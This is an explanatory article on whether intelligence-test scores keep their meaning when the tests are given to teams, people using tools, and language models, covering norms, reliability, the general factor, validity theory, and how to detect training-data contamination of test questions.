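# Construct validity when human intelligence tests are given to groups, people with tools, and language models

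## What an intelligence test score means and what it rests on

An intelligence test is a set of problems used to compare people's mental abilities. Everyone takes it with the same instructions, time limits and marking rules. Most modern tests are batteries of about ten short tests, such as defining words, repeating digits, completing patterns and copying designs with blocks. The examiner combines the results into an overall score, the IQ, and usually a few narrower scores. Schools use these scores to decide who gets extra help, clinicians use them to diagnose intellectual disability, and employers use them to choose between applicants.

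Psychologists built and checked intelligence tests on individuals working without help. Researchers now also give these tests, or tests modelled on them, to teams, to people allowed to use a calculator or an AI assistant, and to language models, the programs behind chatbots. Anyone with the scoring manual can score the answers, but whether a score means the same thing for these test takers as it does for a person working alone is a question of construct validity. A construct is an attribute that a test is meant to measure but that nobody can observe directly, such as reasoning ability. Construct validity is the degree to which evidence and theory support reading a score as a measure of the construct.

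### From answers to an IQ

A raw score is a count of points, and a count of points means little alone, since the test maker could have written easier questions. What gives it meaning is the norm group, a sample of people who took the test before publication and whose results define what counts as average or high. For an IQ, the examiner compares the test taker with people of the same age. If the norm group's mean is $m$ and its standard deviation (the typical distance from the mean) is $s$, a raw score $x$ becomes

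$$IQ = 100 + 15 \times \frac{x - m}{s}.$$

Suppose the norm group averages 50 points with a standard deviation of 10. Someone with 62 points stands 1.2 standard deviations above the mean and gets an IQ of 118, ahead of about 88% of the group. Had the norm group averaged 56, the very same answers would have earned 109. (Many publishers go through percentile ranks instead of this straight formula, so that the scores follow a bell curve, but the idea is the same.)

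By convention, IQ scores have a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 15. A score shows where a person stands relative to a norm group, so the scale has no true zero, and a person who scores 140 does not have twice the ability of a person who scores 70. Scores at the far ends of the scale are also based on very few people, since a bell curve puts only about three people in a norm group of 2,000 above 145.

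Give the same person a second version of the test next week and the score will move a little, because of a lucky guess or a bad night's sleep. Classical test theory, which Peh, Dodgson and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed*, summarise in a short primer, treats an observed score as a true score plus an error, $X = T + E$. Reliability is the share of the variance in observed scores that comes from true scores, $\rho = \sigma_T^2 / \sigma_X^2$. With a reliability of 0.90 the error on an IQ has a standard deviation of $15\sqrt{1 - 0.90}$, or 4.7 points, which leaves a measured 118 compatible with true scores from about 109 to 127. More questions help. A test made $k$ times as long with comparable questions has reliability

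$$\rho_k = \frac{k\rho}{1 + (k-1)\rho},$$

the Spearman–Brown formula. A short test with a reliability of 0.60 reaches 0.75 at double length and 0.86 at four times the length.

Reliability depends on the population as well as the test, because the spread of true scores appears in both the numerator and the denominator of the ratio. If the error stays at 4.7 points but the people taking the same test differ only half as much in true ability, reliability drops from 0.90 to about 0.69. High reliability also doesn't show that a test measures intelligence, since a bathroom scale is very reliable but measures only weight.

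### The positive manifold and the general factor

People who do better than average on one mental test tend to do better than average on the rest. This pattern, called the positive manifold, is perhaps the most secure finding in the field, and it makes it reasonable to combine scores on vocabulary, digit span and pattern completion into one number. *g versus c* (Rowe, Hattie and Hester, 2021) recounts that Charles Spearman set out his theory of general intelligence in 1904 to explain why results in different school subjects correlated positively. Researchers have since found the same pattern across test batteries, populations and cultures.

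Spearman explained the correlations between tests with a single variable, $g$, on which every test depends to some degree. If each test is scaled to have mean 0 and standard deviation 1, the model for test $j$ is $z_j = \lambda_j g + u_j$. The factor loading $\lambda_j$ measures how strongly the test depends on $g$, and $u_j$ is the part of the score specific to that test. If the specific parts are uncorrelated, two tests correlate at exactly the product of their loadings. Loadings of 0.8 for vocabulary, 0.7 for patterns and 0.6 for digit span imply correlations of 0.56, 0.48 and 0.42. Factor analysis works in the other direction, starting from the correlations and looking for loadings that would reproduce them. Four tests give six correlations but only four loadings to fit, so with four or more tests the one-factor model can fail to match the data.

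A related method, principal component analysis, looks for the weighted sum of the tests that captures as much of their total variance as possible. Reports of a general factor often lead with the share of variance that this first component takes, and the share is easy to misread, so it pays to work out what it must be in a simple case. Let $k$ tests all correlate with each other at the same value $r$. Their correlation matrix has 1 on the diagonal and $r$ everywhere else. Multiply the matrix by a column of ones, and every row returns $1 + (k-1)r$. That number is therefore an eigenvalue, the variance that lies along the direction "all tests together". Any direction at right angles to it, such as "vocabulary minus digit span", has the eigenvalue $1 - r$, and there are $k - 1$ such directions. The eigenvalues sum to $k$, the total variance. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*,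 defines the first component's share as the largest eigenvalue divided by the sum of all of them, which here is

$$\frac{1 + (k-1)r}{k}.$$

When five tests all correlate with each other at 0.3, the first principal component explains 2.2/5, or 44%, of their total variance. It would still explain 1/5, or 20%, if the tests did not correlate at all, because each of the five components would then explain an equal share.

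| Tests in the battery | r = 0 | r = 0.3 | r = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 33% | 53% | 67% |
| 5 | 20% | 44% | 60% |
| 10 | 10% | 37% | 55% |
| 15 | 7% | 35% | 53% |

So the first component's share of variance can't be interpreted without knowing how many tests were included. The minimum share is higher in a small sample, because the component also captures correlations that arose by chance. The component also overstates how much variance the general factor explains. In the one-factor model with equal loadings, $\lambda^2 = r$, so at $r = 0.3$ the factor accounts for 30% of the variance. The other 14 points of the 44% are test-specific variance that the component includes. This excess, $(1-r)/k$, shrinks only as the battery grows.

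Krakauer puts the general factor's usual share of the variance in human batteries at 40 to 60%, as do Conway, Kovacs and colleagues (2021) in *Individual Differences in Attention and Intelligence*. By the formula, that corresponds to average correlations between about 0.33 and 0.56 in a ten-test battery. These are well above zero but well below what we would expect from ten measurements of one ability. Comparisons of whole batteries give better evidence that $g$ is not just a product of which tests were chosen. Krakauer cites work in which the general factors from independently constructed batteries correlated above 0.95.

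### The hierarchy of abilities

Even after $g$ is accounted for, tests form clusters. Vocabulary, for example, is more closely related to general knowledge than to mental rotation. In 1993 John Carroll published a huge survey of factor analyses and arranged the results in three layers, with $g$ at the top, broad abilities in the middle and narrow ones at the bottom. Test makers combined his scheme with an older one by Raymond Cattell and John Horn to form Cattell-Horn-Carroll (CHC) theory, now the most widely recognised classification of mental abilities. Its best-known broad abilities, as *Cognitive Abilities and School Achievement* defines them, are fluid intelligence (reasoning about new problems without relying on prior knowledge) and crystallised intelligence (knowledge and skill built up through experience and schooling). Others include quantitative knowledge, visual-spatial ability,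 auditory processing and short-term memory. The number of broad abilities is not settled. Carroll had eight, and *Giftedness* reports a later version with sixteen.

*Carroll's Three-Stratum (3S) Cognitive Ability Theory at 30 Years* (McGrew, 2023) reports that CHC theory became the basis of most major individually administered intelligence tests, some of which McGrew helped to build. McGrew says that the test author Richard Woodcock got Horn and Carroll to agree to the name in 1999, mainly so that teams working on two new batteries could talk to each other. The three theorists never agreed about $g$, the general factor at the top of the hierarchy. Horn thought it was a statistical abstraction with no counterpart in the brain, while Carroll believed in it but granted in print that it might be a "mathematical artifact".

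Critics have complained of circularity because publishers used CHC theory to design batteries, then used those batteries' norm data to confirm it. McGrew calls the objection now moot and points to an analysis of more than 3,900 people across six batteries, which supported the CHC classification of all but one of 66 tests. That answers the charge that the evidence relies on one publisher's tests. But all six batteries measured people, so the classification describes how people differ.

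### Is g a cause or a summary?

*Network Models for Cognitive Development and Intelligence* (van der Maas, Kan and colleagues, 2017) explains the dispute over $g$ with two examples. Factor-analysing readings from a set of mediocre thermometers in many places yields temperature, a real thing that caused the readings. Factor-analysing economic statistics yields an index, which usefully summarises an economy but causes nothing in it. Spearman took $g$ to be like temperature, while his critics take it to be like the index.

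In 1916 Godfrey Thomson proposed an alternative, that the mind might contain a great many small independent processes, which he called bonds, and that each test might draw on a sample of them. Two tests would then correlate simply because their samples overlap. If every test draws a random 30% of equally weighted bonds, any two tests share, on average, 30% of the bonds each one uses, and they correlate at about 0.3. Five such tests produce the 44% first component in the table above, even in a mind with no general ability. Of a thousand bonds, only two or three would be used in all five tests.

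Thomson's theory lost support for decades, partly because he never identified the bonds with actual mental processes. Arthur Jensen and Hans Eysenck added empirical objections. Some very narrow tests load highly on $g$, though they should sample few bonds. Repeating digits forwards and repeating them backwards are similar tasks, yet scores on them often correlate only modestly. Brain damage can also eliminate one specific ability, whereas a theory of widely shared processes predicts general impairment. Van der Maas and colleagues doubt that these findings are robust.

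Kovacs and Conway's process overlap theory repairs the bonds idea by naming the processes. Some are general, chiefly the control of attention, and others belong to one domain, such as spatial or verbal work. A test question may call on several domains, and a person must manage each one to solve it. If a person has a 0.9 chance of managing the attentional part of a spatial puzzle and a 0.5 chance of managing the spatial part, the chance of solving it is 0.45, and better attention cannot make up for the weak spatial skill. So many tests draw on attention control that a general factor appears, although no single process is used in every question. Conway and colleagues concede that the theory's first version treated the attentional system as a black box.

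Mutualism, the proposal of van der Maas and others, starts from growth. A child's abilities help each other along: a larger vocabulary makes reasoning easier, and better reasoning makes new words easier to learn. The model borrows its equation from ecology, where species in a shared habitat can promote each other's growth:

$$\frac{dx_i}{dt} = a_i x_i\left(1 - \frac{x_i}{K_i}\right) + a_i \sum_{j \neq i} \frac{M_{ij}\,x_i x_j}{K_i}.$$

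Here $x_i$ is the level of ability $i$, $a_i$ is its growth rate, $K_i$ is the limit that genes and environment set for it, and $M_{ij}$ is how strongly ability $j$ boosts it. The first term alone gives an S-shaped curve that levels off at $K_i$. When growth stops, $x_i = K_i + \sum_{j \ne i} M_{ij}x_j$, which is each ability's own limit plus a boost from the others. Even if the limits are unrelated, so that the abilities have no common source, two abilities with equally varied limits and a mutual influence of 0.2 correlate at 0.38 once they have grown.

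Correlations from a single testing session mostly cannot decide between these accounts. Van der Maas and colleagues point out that a mutualism model with equal influences and a one-factor model with equal loadings imply the same covariance matrix, and Conway and colleagues say that the $g$ model and the sampling model are each statistically sufficient to explain the positive manifold. Following children over time should help more, but the results are shaky. A study of 160 Chinese schoolchildren tested on three occasions concluded that associative learning and fluid intelligence strengthen each other. In *Inconclusive mutually reinforcing effects between associative learning and fluid intelligence*, Sorjonen, Melin and Melin (2026) simulated data with the same correlations and fitted five models, and all five fitted excellently. Only the original model showed reinforcement. Two models run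 backwards in time suggested the opposite, one showed no effect, and one fitted without any direct influence between the abilities.

Defenders of a causal $g$ are in no better position, because a century of work has produced no agreement on what it is or how it acts. This hardly matters to a school that wants to predict grades, since the score predicts them under any of the theories, but it matters a great deal to anyone who wants to apply the score to a different kind of test taker. If $g$ is a real common cause, the new kind of test taker may or may not have it. If the correlations between tests come from overlapping processes or childhood growth, the new kind of test taker would need to share these too, or there is no reason to expect the correlations that justify a single number. Under every theory, the general factor describes differences within a population. Among cars, for example,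 top speed, acceleration and comfort are correlated because expensive cars have more of each, although no single part produces all three.

### How validity came to mean an argument

Early testers considered a test valid if it predicted something people cared about. Alfred Binet's scale, the ancestor of the IQ test, first won acceptance because children's scores tended to agree with their teachers' judgments. In *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, Cronbach and Meehl (1955) noted that psychologists had since begun using the scores to question those judgments. If a child had an IQ of 135 and three teachers complained about how stupid he was, psychologists asked what was distorting the teachers' judgment or holding back the child's schoolwork, rather than concluding that the test had failed. Similarly, the thermometer began as a stand-in for the sense of touch and was later used to correct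 it.

When no outside measure is better than the test itself, Cronbach and Meehl proposed checking the test against a theory. They defined a construct as "some postulated attribute of people, assumed to be reflected in test performance", and held that it gets its meaning from a nomological network, a web of laws that tie it to other constructs and, at some points, to things one can observe. The test's validity depends on whether the network's predictions hold.

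Their own illustration is an intelligence test. An investigator includes vocabulary, arithmetic, general information and similarities, along with reaction time, the judging of line lengths and a test of touch. The first four correlate and the other tests do not, so the investigator drops them and decides that intelligence is the manipulation of words. Low scorers also misread complex directions and fall for bad arguments, which is consistent with this interpretation. Then a block-design test with instructions given in mime loads heavily on the same factor, so the investigator has to abandon the verbal interpretation. The scores are sound throughout, but the investigator has to keep revising the account of what they measure.

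Cronbach and Meehl wanted the degree of validity stated as definitely as possible, with bounds where an exact figure is unavailable, but few claims about intelligence, human or otherwise, come with such bounds. For example, if creativity is defined as independent of knowledge and a proposed creativity test correlates at 0.40 with arithmetic knowledge, then at least 16% (0.40 squared) of the test's reliable variance reflects something other than creativity. If the test also correlates at 0.60 with a laboratory task that requires some creativity, a tentative lower bound for creativity's share of that variance is 36% (0.60 squared). Creativity's share would then be between 36% and 84%.

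Samuel Messick of the Educational Testing Service, the American test publisher, treated the older kinds of validity as parts of construct validity. In *Validity of Psychological Assessment* (1995), Messick argued that validity is a property of the meaning of scores, not of the test, because scores depend on the questions, the respondent and the setting. The current US professional standards for testing, quoted in Shepard's *Evaluating test validity* (2016), likewise attach validity to interpretations of scores for proposed uses. On this view, a claim that a test is valid must specify how its scores will be interpreted and used.

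A score can mislead in two ways. The test may leave out part of the construct, which Messick calls construct underrepresentation, or it may measure something outside the construct, which is construct-irrelevant variance. For example, poor readers who know their history may score low on a history test written in difficult prose. Irrelevant factors can also raise scores, as in Messick's examples of a reading passage that some pupils already know well and a sight-reading exercise that the musician has already practised. What counts as irrelevant depends on the construct, and people can disagree about it. Skill at explaining mathematics is irrelevant to a test of mathematical knowledge but relevant to a test of "mathematical power" if that construct includes communication.

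Messick also allowed that scores can describe groups, institutions and objects, so his theory is not limited to testing individuals. He considered it a continuing empirical question whether a score keeps its meaning from one population or setting to another.

Michael Kane, another measurement theorist, turned these ideas into a procedure testers can follow. *A contemporary approach to validity arguments*, a guide to his method, lists four inferences. With an IQ test, the examiner first infers a score from what the child did and said (scoring). The second inference is from that score to how the child would do on all the similar questions the publisher could have asked (generalisation), and the third is from there to how well the child reasons in lessons and in life (extrapolation). Finally, the school decides on a placement (implications). Each step needs its own evidence. High reliability,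 for example, supports generalisation but not extrapolation. Testers should put the most effort into the most doubtful step.

### What testers take for granted with one unaided person

A psychologist who gives an intelligence test to a twelve-year-old first checks the child's age, eyesight and first language. The manual's interpretation of the score also depends on many other conditions, which nobody checks because testing a single human being more or less guarantees them.

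The meaning of a child's intelligence test score depends first on there being a single test taker. The same child answers every question without help, and the score goes into that child's school record. The idea of a true score requires this because it presumes an ability that stays constant while luck and tiredness make scores vary. The child also belongs to the population from which the publisher drew the norm group, so "ahead of 88%" compares the child with others from the same population.

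The questions on an intelligence test are new to the child, or nearly so, because publishers guard them and a person can memorise only so much. Testers have long worried about coaching, and Cronbach and Meehl pass on a sensible rule for judging its effect. If coaching improves schoolwork along with the score, the test still measures intellectual functioning, but if it improves only the score, the test is a poor measure. The examiner has no need to apply this rule to a child who hasn't been coached.

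Many tests work only because of human limits. Repeating nine digits is hard for someone with an ordinary memory and no pencil. A question about a distant capital city can stand in for years of learning because no child has read everything. A right answer is evidence of ability as long as the test taker can't get it in some easier way, and a person working alone without tools can't. Psychologists who compare human populations test whether questions relate to ability in the same way in each population, a condition called measurement invariance. But the people they compare all have human bodies and human childhoods, and know roughly what a test is.

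The last assumption concerns the abilities the battery omits. Ten short tests sample a small part of what anyone would call intelligence, so every IQ test underrepresents its construct. This matters little when the test takers are people, because the missing abilities either correlate with the tested ones or are so common that testing them would waste time. Almost every child who can define "reluctant" and finish a pattern can also recognise a chair from behind, follow a conversation and remember how the morning began.

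## Deciding who the test taker is and what the score should show

The test taker is whatever produces the answers. When a child takes a test alone, it is clear who that is, but with a team, a language model or a person using a phone, the tester has to decide what counts as part of the test taker. The tester needs to decide this before the first question, because it determines which changes make a new test taker and which are only chance variation.

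### Drawing the boundary

Suppose a company gives a test battery to teams of five from several departments. If it wants to know how well five specific people work together, perhaps because they will share a project for a year, replacing one of them creates a new test taker. The company may instead want to know how well a department's teams do in general, in which case the choice of members is a source of error. If 60% of the variance in scores comes from differences between departments, 30% from who was on the team and 10% from luck on the day, the scores have a reliability of 0.90 as measures of the specific teams but only 0.60 as measures of the departments. Testing three separate teams per department would raise the 0.60 to 0.82, while testing one team three times would raise it only to 0.64.

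When a person takes a test with a tool, the tester has to name the tool and its version. A calculator from 2010 still works as it did, but a company can replace the model behind an AI assistant at any time, so someone who scores higher in June than in May may have learned nothing. If everyone uses the same assistant, differences in scores still come from the people, including their skill at using it. If people bring their own assistants, a high score may only reflect a better subscription. Such a score can support a claim about the person and the tool together, but not about the person alone.

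A language model's weights, the billions of numbers set by training, never take a test by themselves. Somebody has to write a prompt, choose a rule for turning the model's probabilities into words, and decide whether the model may run code or search the web. *From Prompts to Constructs* (Lin, 2027) reports that trivial changes to a prompt, such as extra spaces or different punctuation, have moved accuracy by up to 76 percentage points. That is the extreme case, from studies of 2024 and 2025, and newer models may be less fragile. *GYROval* (Didenko, Shabanova and colleagues, 2026), a test of cultural values in language models, cites an experiment in which GPT-4 chose the same answer slot up to 92% of the time. The experimenters removed the bias only by averaging over all 32 versions of the prompt. Such an average comes close to describing the weights alone, while a score from one prompt also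 reflects that prompt.

Repeated attempts change the test taker too. If a model solves a puzzle in 30% of independent attempts, it has an 83% chance of solving it at least once in five, but something still has to select the right answer. If the rule is to accept only an answer that at least three of the five attempts produce, the chance of success falls to 16%. The selection procedure should therefore count as part of the test taker.

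Product names don't reliably show whether two models should count as the same test taker. Plisiecki, Siudaj and colleagues (2026), in *The Shared Latent Structure of LLM Psychometric Responses*, gave 45 psychological questionnaires to 50 models. On the dimension where the models differed most, GPT-5.4 scored 1.42 and GPT-5.4-Pro scored −10.34, a gap of nearly two thirds of the whole range.

Once the tester has decided what counts as the test taker, they still need a population to compare it with. A norm group of individuals is unsuitable for a team, because a team with an "IQ" of 130 has outscored about 98% of people working alone but may still be ordinary among teams.

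### What comparing many test takers leaves open about one

The general factor $g$ comes from comparing people. *Defining intelligence* (Gignac and Szodorai, 2024) recounts that even Arthur Jensen, who believed firmly in $g$, thought it was a misunderstanding to call it a psychological process. Researchers can study a process in a single person, as Hermann Ebbinghaus did when he worked out basic facts about memory by testing only himself. However many tests he took at a single point in his life, his results alone could not have revealed $g$.

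Correlations across people and correlations within one person over time can differ widely without either being wrong. Suppose people's long-run levels in vocabulary and digit span correlate at 0.7, and a person's daily ups and downs on one test are unrelated to those on the other. If long-run levels account for 80% of the variance in each test's scores on any given day, a psychologist who tests everybody once will find a correlation of $0.7 \times 0.8 = 0.56$, while a colleague who tests one person every day for a year will find a correlation of about zero.

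Schmiedek, Lövdén and colleagues (2020), in *Within-person structures of daily cognitive performance differ from between-person structures*, compared how scores vary between people with how they vary within one person from day to day. They had 101 young adults do nine tasks of speed, memory and working memory on about 100 days over six months, and worked out how each person's scores on the tasks rose and fell together. The patterns varied from person to person and were very different from the usual pattern between people, with $g$ much less prominent. This isn't so surprising, because some causes of differences between people, such as genes, stay the same within a person, and some causes of daily change, such as the weather, are the same for everyone in town.

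Gignac and Szodorai read these results more favourably to $g$. Working memory and memory for events still tended to rise and fall together within people, which they think makes a common foundation plausible. This reading is complicated by the fact that practice changed the tasks. The working memory tasks correlated with a reasoning test at 0.82 to 0.96 before the 100 days, but at only 0.50 to 0.68 afterwards. Even the favourable reading depends on having followed individuals over time.

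Researchers disagree about whether $g$ can be a cause if it does nothing inside a person. Borsboom (2017), in *What is causal about individual differences?*, describes the position that differences in such a variable may cause score differences between people even if the variable has no causal role within any one of them. Naftali Weinberger had objected that a cause must operate within the person. Borsboom credits him with making clear how strong the assumptions behind models with such variables are.

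The dimension that Plisiecki and colleagues found among language models shows how easily a factor can be misread. It explained 47.1% of the variance in the questionnaire scores, whereas the first component of unrelated scores from 50 models would explain about 8% by chance. The questionnaires were meant to measure empathy, mindfulness, emotion regulation and much else, but the dimension partly reflected how readily a model endorses statements about having inner experiences, and partly how far it avoids socially desirable answers. These explanations are incomplete, since human ratings of six properties of the questions, including these two, explained only 22.1% of the variation in how strongly individual questions were related to the dimension. The models differ along this dimension, but this is not evidence that any of them has a corresponding internal component.

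### When a thousand answers are one case

Factor analysis needs many cases, and the easiest way to get them from a language model is to ask it the same questions repeatedly. In *Cognitive phantoms in LLMs through the lens of latent variables*, Peereboom, Schwabe and Kleinberg (2024) gave a 60-question personality questionnaire with six expected factors to three GPT models, about 400 times each, and treated each model as a population of respondents. The answers of 365 people fitted the six factors only moderately well. For GPT-3.5, the analysis gave correlations above 1, which are impossible, and for GPT-4 it never reached a solution. GPT-4 Turbo gave the same answer to some questions every time, so the researchers couldn't analyse its answers at all.

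*Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead* (Sühr, Dorner and colleagues, 2026) reports the results of giving GPT-4 a personality test 100 times. A statement about being inventive had a factor loading of 0.25 on open-mindedness, compared with 0.60 in a sample of 470 people.

These results are weaker evidence of a difference between models and people than they appear to be. In the classical equation $X = T + E$, one model with fixed settings has the same true score $T$ in every run. All the variance between runs is then error, the reliability is zero, and a factor analysis can only describe the structure of that error. The experiments did not quite fit this case, because Peereboom and colleagues varied the temperature, a setting that controls how random the answers are, and Sühr and colleagues left each run's earlier answers in the prompt, where they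 could influence later ones. When Schmiedek's volunteers took the same tests 100 times, their results didn't reproduce the between-person pattern either. Peereboom and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can validate an instrument on a single individual, and Sühr and colleagues call treating a model as a population disputable.

Repeated runs do give a more precise score for the one model. What they can't do is stand in for more models. If a researcher runs $m$ models $n$ times each, and differences between models account for a share $\rho$ of the variance, the results carry about as much information about the average model as

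$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{mn}{1 + \rho(n-1)}$$

independent cases. The denominator is the design effect, which Didenko and colleagues take from survey sampling. Ten models with 100 runs each give 1,000 results, but at $\rho = 0.5$ these are worth only about 20 cases, and no number of extra runs can raise the figure above $m/\rho$, which is also 20. *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025) accordingly tells researchers to plan their sample size around independent units and not the raw count of answers. Small panels distort significance tests as well. According to Didenko and colleagues, with 11 to 20 models a test that should give false positives 5% of the time gives them 8 to 12% of the time.

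Ten language models are rarely ten independent cases. Sühr and colleagues point out that one public leaderboard listed about 4,500 models, many of them built on very few pretrained ones. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared models' wrong answers, because two good models will agree on most right answers anyway. They examined 71 models on a multiple-choice test with three wrong options per question. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% by chance. For two related Llama models the figure was 97%. A Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public statement connecting the two models.

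In a larger set of 349 models, a shared developer and a shared architecture were each associated with more agreement. More accurate models also made more similar mistakes, even when they came from different companies. Picking one model per company therefore reduces the dependence but does not remove it.

Biologists have the same problem with related species. *Phylogenetic effective sample size* (2015) explains that species on a family tree usually amount to fewer independent observations than their number, and in extreme cases to one. By the formula above, 20 models in four unrelated families of five, with scores that correlate at 0.8 within a family, count as 4.8 independent models. This matters when someone uses the scores of ten models to make a claim about language models in general, but not when a buyer only wants to know which of those ten scores highest.

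### Whether a human test can apply at all

Sühr and colleagues argue that people make a mistake when they read a language model's score on a human test as a human trait. They compare this to strapping a heart rate monitor to a robot arm. The monitor may well show a number, but the robot has no pulse, and nobody would take a reading of zero to mean that it had died.

Psychologists propose a construct to explain human behaviour, then choose and calibrate questions on a sample of the group the test is for. A language model doesn't belong to that group, so the loadings may not hold for it and the score may predict nothing. Sühr and colleagues call this population mismatch. They also describe a deeper problem, construct mismatch. The construct summarises regularities in the behaviour of beings with bodies and social lives, and it may be a bad way to describe how models differ. Testers could in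 principle fix population mismatch by recalibrating the questions on a sample of models, though models change so quickly that it's unclear what a representative sample would be. Recalibration wouldn't help if the construct itself is wrong for models.

One reply is that a pulse is part of a mechanism, whereas intelligence may be a capacity that different mechanisms can provide. A flow meter can correctly measure litres per minute from either a heart or a mechanical pump. Patients with some types of implanted heart pump have no pulse that a doctor can feel, but their blood still circulates. The computer scientists Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter defined intelligence in this functional way, without requiring a brain, as "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments".

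Gignac and Szodorai define human intelligence as the maximal capacity to achieve a novel goal using perceptual and cognitive processes, and artificial intelligence as the same capacity exercised through computational algorithms. They fault Legg and Hutter for leaving out the novelty of the goal, maximal capacity and the mechanism. Because the two definitions are parallel, people and AI systems can both be tested with standardised tasks that are new to them and have checkable answers. But each definition names a different process, so the same score need not reflect the same attribute. Gignac and Szodorai also object to defining artificial general intelligence as human-level performance. Researchers have found general factors in dogs and orangutans, so a general factor doesn't mark any particular level of ability. Gignac and Szodorai would use "artificial general intelligence" for the variance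 that AI systems' scores on different tasks have in common, which again makes it a property of a population of systems.

The functional reply succeeds for modest claims. If a system solves new pattern puzzles, it has that ability whatever it is made of. The heart rate monitor is a better analogy for personality questionnaires, which have no right answers and are the worked example in Sühr and colleagues' argument.

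Scores on a few short tests don't always show ability across "a wide range of environments". Gignac and Szodorai describe a student, known as DD, who could repeat 106 digits after about 600 hours of practice, while a typical adult manages seven. In another study, training people to remember digits didn't even improve their memory for letters. Digit span is a useful sign of wider memory ability among people who haven't trained for it, which excludes both DD and a language model that can copy a long list of digits from its prompt. Anyone who defines intelligence by what a system can do therefore has to test a wide range of goals and environments directly, which the makers of human test batteries never needed to do.

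How much evidence a score needs depends on how it will be used. In Lin's account of psychological research on language models, accuracy and reliability may be enough for using a model to classify text, but a claim that the model helps explain human thought needs evidence about its internal processes. Ranking models requires relatively little evidence. Didenko and colleagues found that the order of their models held across roles, topics, languages and temperatures, even where the scores moved by more than 20% of the scale. Models have an advantage over people for studying mechanisms, because a researcher can change one detail of a question and ask again without the first attempt affecting the second.

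| Intended use | Test taker | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| Ranking models | Each model with the same prompt, tools and number of attempts | The order holds with new questions and other prompt formats |
| Comparing models with people | A model with stated settings, and a sample from a stated human population | The questions are new to both, and relate to the construct in the same way in both |
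| Predicting work | The same model and settings, team, or person with a tool that will do the work | Scores predict results on a criterion task (a task outside the battery) across independent test takers |
| Inferring a mechanism | One test taker, studied many times | Changes to the questions or to the system's internal workings have the effects that the proposed mechanism predicts |

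## Checking whether the test taker has seen the questions

Comparing a language model with people requires questions that are new to both. Keeping the questions secret mostly ensures this for people, but developers train language models on a large part of the public internet, so the training data may include a question and its answer. Researchers call it contamination when the training data contains test questions or close copies of them.

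A pattern puzzle might show a three-by-three grid of shapes with the last shape missing. Someone who has never seen it has to find the rule behind the rows and apply it, while someone who remembers the grid from last month can pick the striped triangle from memory. Both earn the point, even though the second person didn't have to reason.

Exposure also does more than add points. Suppose a test taker can solve a share $p$ of the questions by reasoning and remembers the answers to a share $r$ of them, regardless of which ones it could have solved. Its expected score is

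$$p + r(1-p).$$

With half the answers remembered, a weak reasoner with $p = 0.2$ scores 0.60 and a strong one with $p = 0.9$ scores 0.95. The weak one gains 40 percentage points and the strong one 5, which halves the difference between them from 70 points to 35. So even if all the models were trained on the same internet text, their scores reflect reasoning less than they would if no answers were remembered.

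### Practice, coaching and leaks among people

People score higher when they retake a test. In 2007, John Hausknecht and colleagues pooled 107 samples with more than 134,000 people and found an average gain of 0.26 standard deviations on cognitive tests, or about 4 IQ points. Coaching and repeating the identical test both made the gain larger.

James Kulik and colleagues (1984) combined 40 studies, and their results help separate memory for particular questions from familiarity with the kind of question. They found that one practice session raised scores by 0.42 standard deviations (about 6 IQ points) if people then took the same test, and by 0.23 (about 3.5 points) if they took a parallel version with different questions. More than half of the gain therefore remained when the questions changed, presumably because people had learned how to pace themselves, what the instructions meant and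 what sort of rule to look for.

Heavy practice can also change what a task measures, as it did for the working memory tasks in the study by Schmiedek and colleagues.

Test takers can pool the questions they remember, even if each remembers only a few. In 2002 the Educational Testing Service withdrew the computer version of the GRE, an American test for admission to graduate school, in China, Taiwan and South Korea after finding websites where earlier test takers had posted questions from memory. A student would have had to find and study those sites, but a language model's developers may collect such pages without knowing that they contain test questions.

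### What a model may have met in training

The simplest case is verbatim exposure, where the training data contained both the question and its answer. They don't have to appear together in the form the tester uses. A forum thread in which people argue about puzzle 12 and settle on an answer may be enough.

A model may instead have been trained on close variants of the questions, such as a translation, a paraphrase, or the same grid with circles in place of squares. In 2023, Shuo Yang and colleagues tested the effect of such variants by training a small open model, Llama 2 with 13 billion parameters, on reworded questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge. The training raised its score from about 55% to about 86%, level with GPT-4, the leading model at the time, without making it as capable as GPT-4 at anything else.

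A test taker can train heavily on a type of question without seeing any of the test's own questions. The British psychologist John Raven designed the matrix puzzle in 1936, and people have published puzzles of this kind ever since. In 1990, Patricia Carpenter, Marcel Just and Peter Shell analysed the advanced version of Raven's test and found that five kinds of rule accounted for nearly all of it (one, for example, adds the shapes in two cells to make the third). A test taker who already knows these rules has much less to work out. It's easy to write a program that generates a million such puzzles with answers, and developers can reward a model for each one it solves. This training isn't contamination in the sense used here, and it's no more cheating than a preparation course is, but a trained test taker is doing a different task from a person who is seeing matrix puzzles for the first time.

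### Methods of detection

The most direct check is to write new questions and keep them private. Hugh Zhang and colleagues at Scale AI did this in 2024 for GSM8K, a popular set of school arithmetic problems. They wrote 1,205 new problems in the same style and had people work on both sets under a time limit, which confirmed that the new problems were about as hard as the old. Some models scored up to 8 percentage points lower on the new set, while the best models of the time did about equally well on both. Scores also tended to drop further for models that gave a higher probability to the text of the old problems, as one would expect if they had memorised some of those problems.

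A drop like this is good evidence that exposure helped, provided the new questions are equally hard. The absence of a drop is less informative, because the model may never have seen the old questions, or it may have seen them all but been able to answer them without that exposure. In the formula above, the gain $r(1-p)$ approaches 0 as $p$ approaches 1, however large $r$ is.

Testers can also alter the old questions. In a letter-string analogy, the test taker sees that abcd changes to abce and has to say what ijkl changes to. Taylor Webb and colleagues reported in 2023 that GPT-3 matched or beat university students on problems of this kind. Martha Lewis and Melanie Mitchell then gave people and several GPT models the same kind of problem with a shuffled alphabet, after showing them the new order. People did about as well as before, but the models did worse. Lewis and Mitchell concluded that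 the models' skill depended on familiar material. Webb and colleagues replied that a shuffled alphabet also requires careful counting along an unfamiliar list, which those models did badly for other reasons. They found that GPT-4 solved the shuffled problems about as well as people once it could run code to do the counting.

Both sides have a point, and the dispute would apply to any altered test. An alteration that removes the benefit of memory may introduce a new difficulty, and that difficulty may be greater for models than for people. (The models in that exchange are now several generations old, so the scores themselves say little about current ones.)

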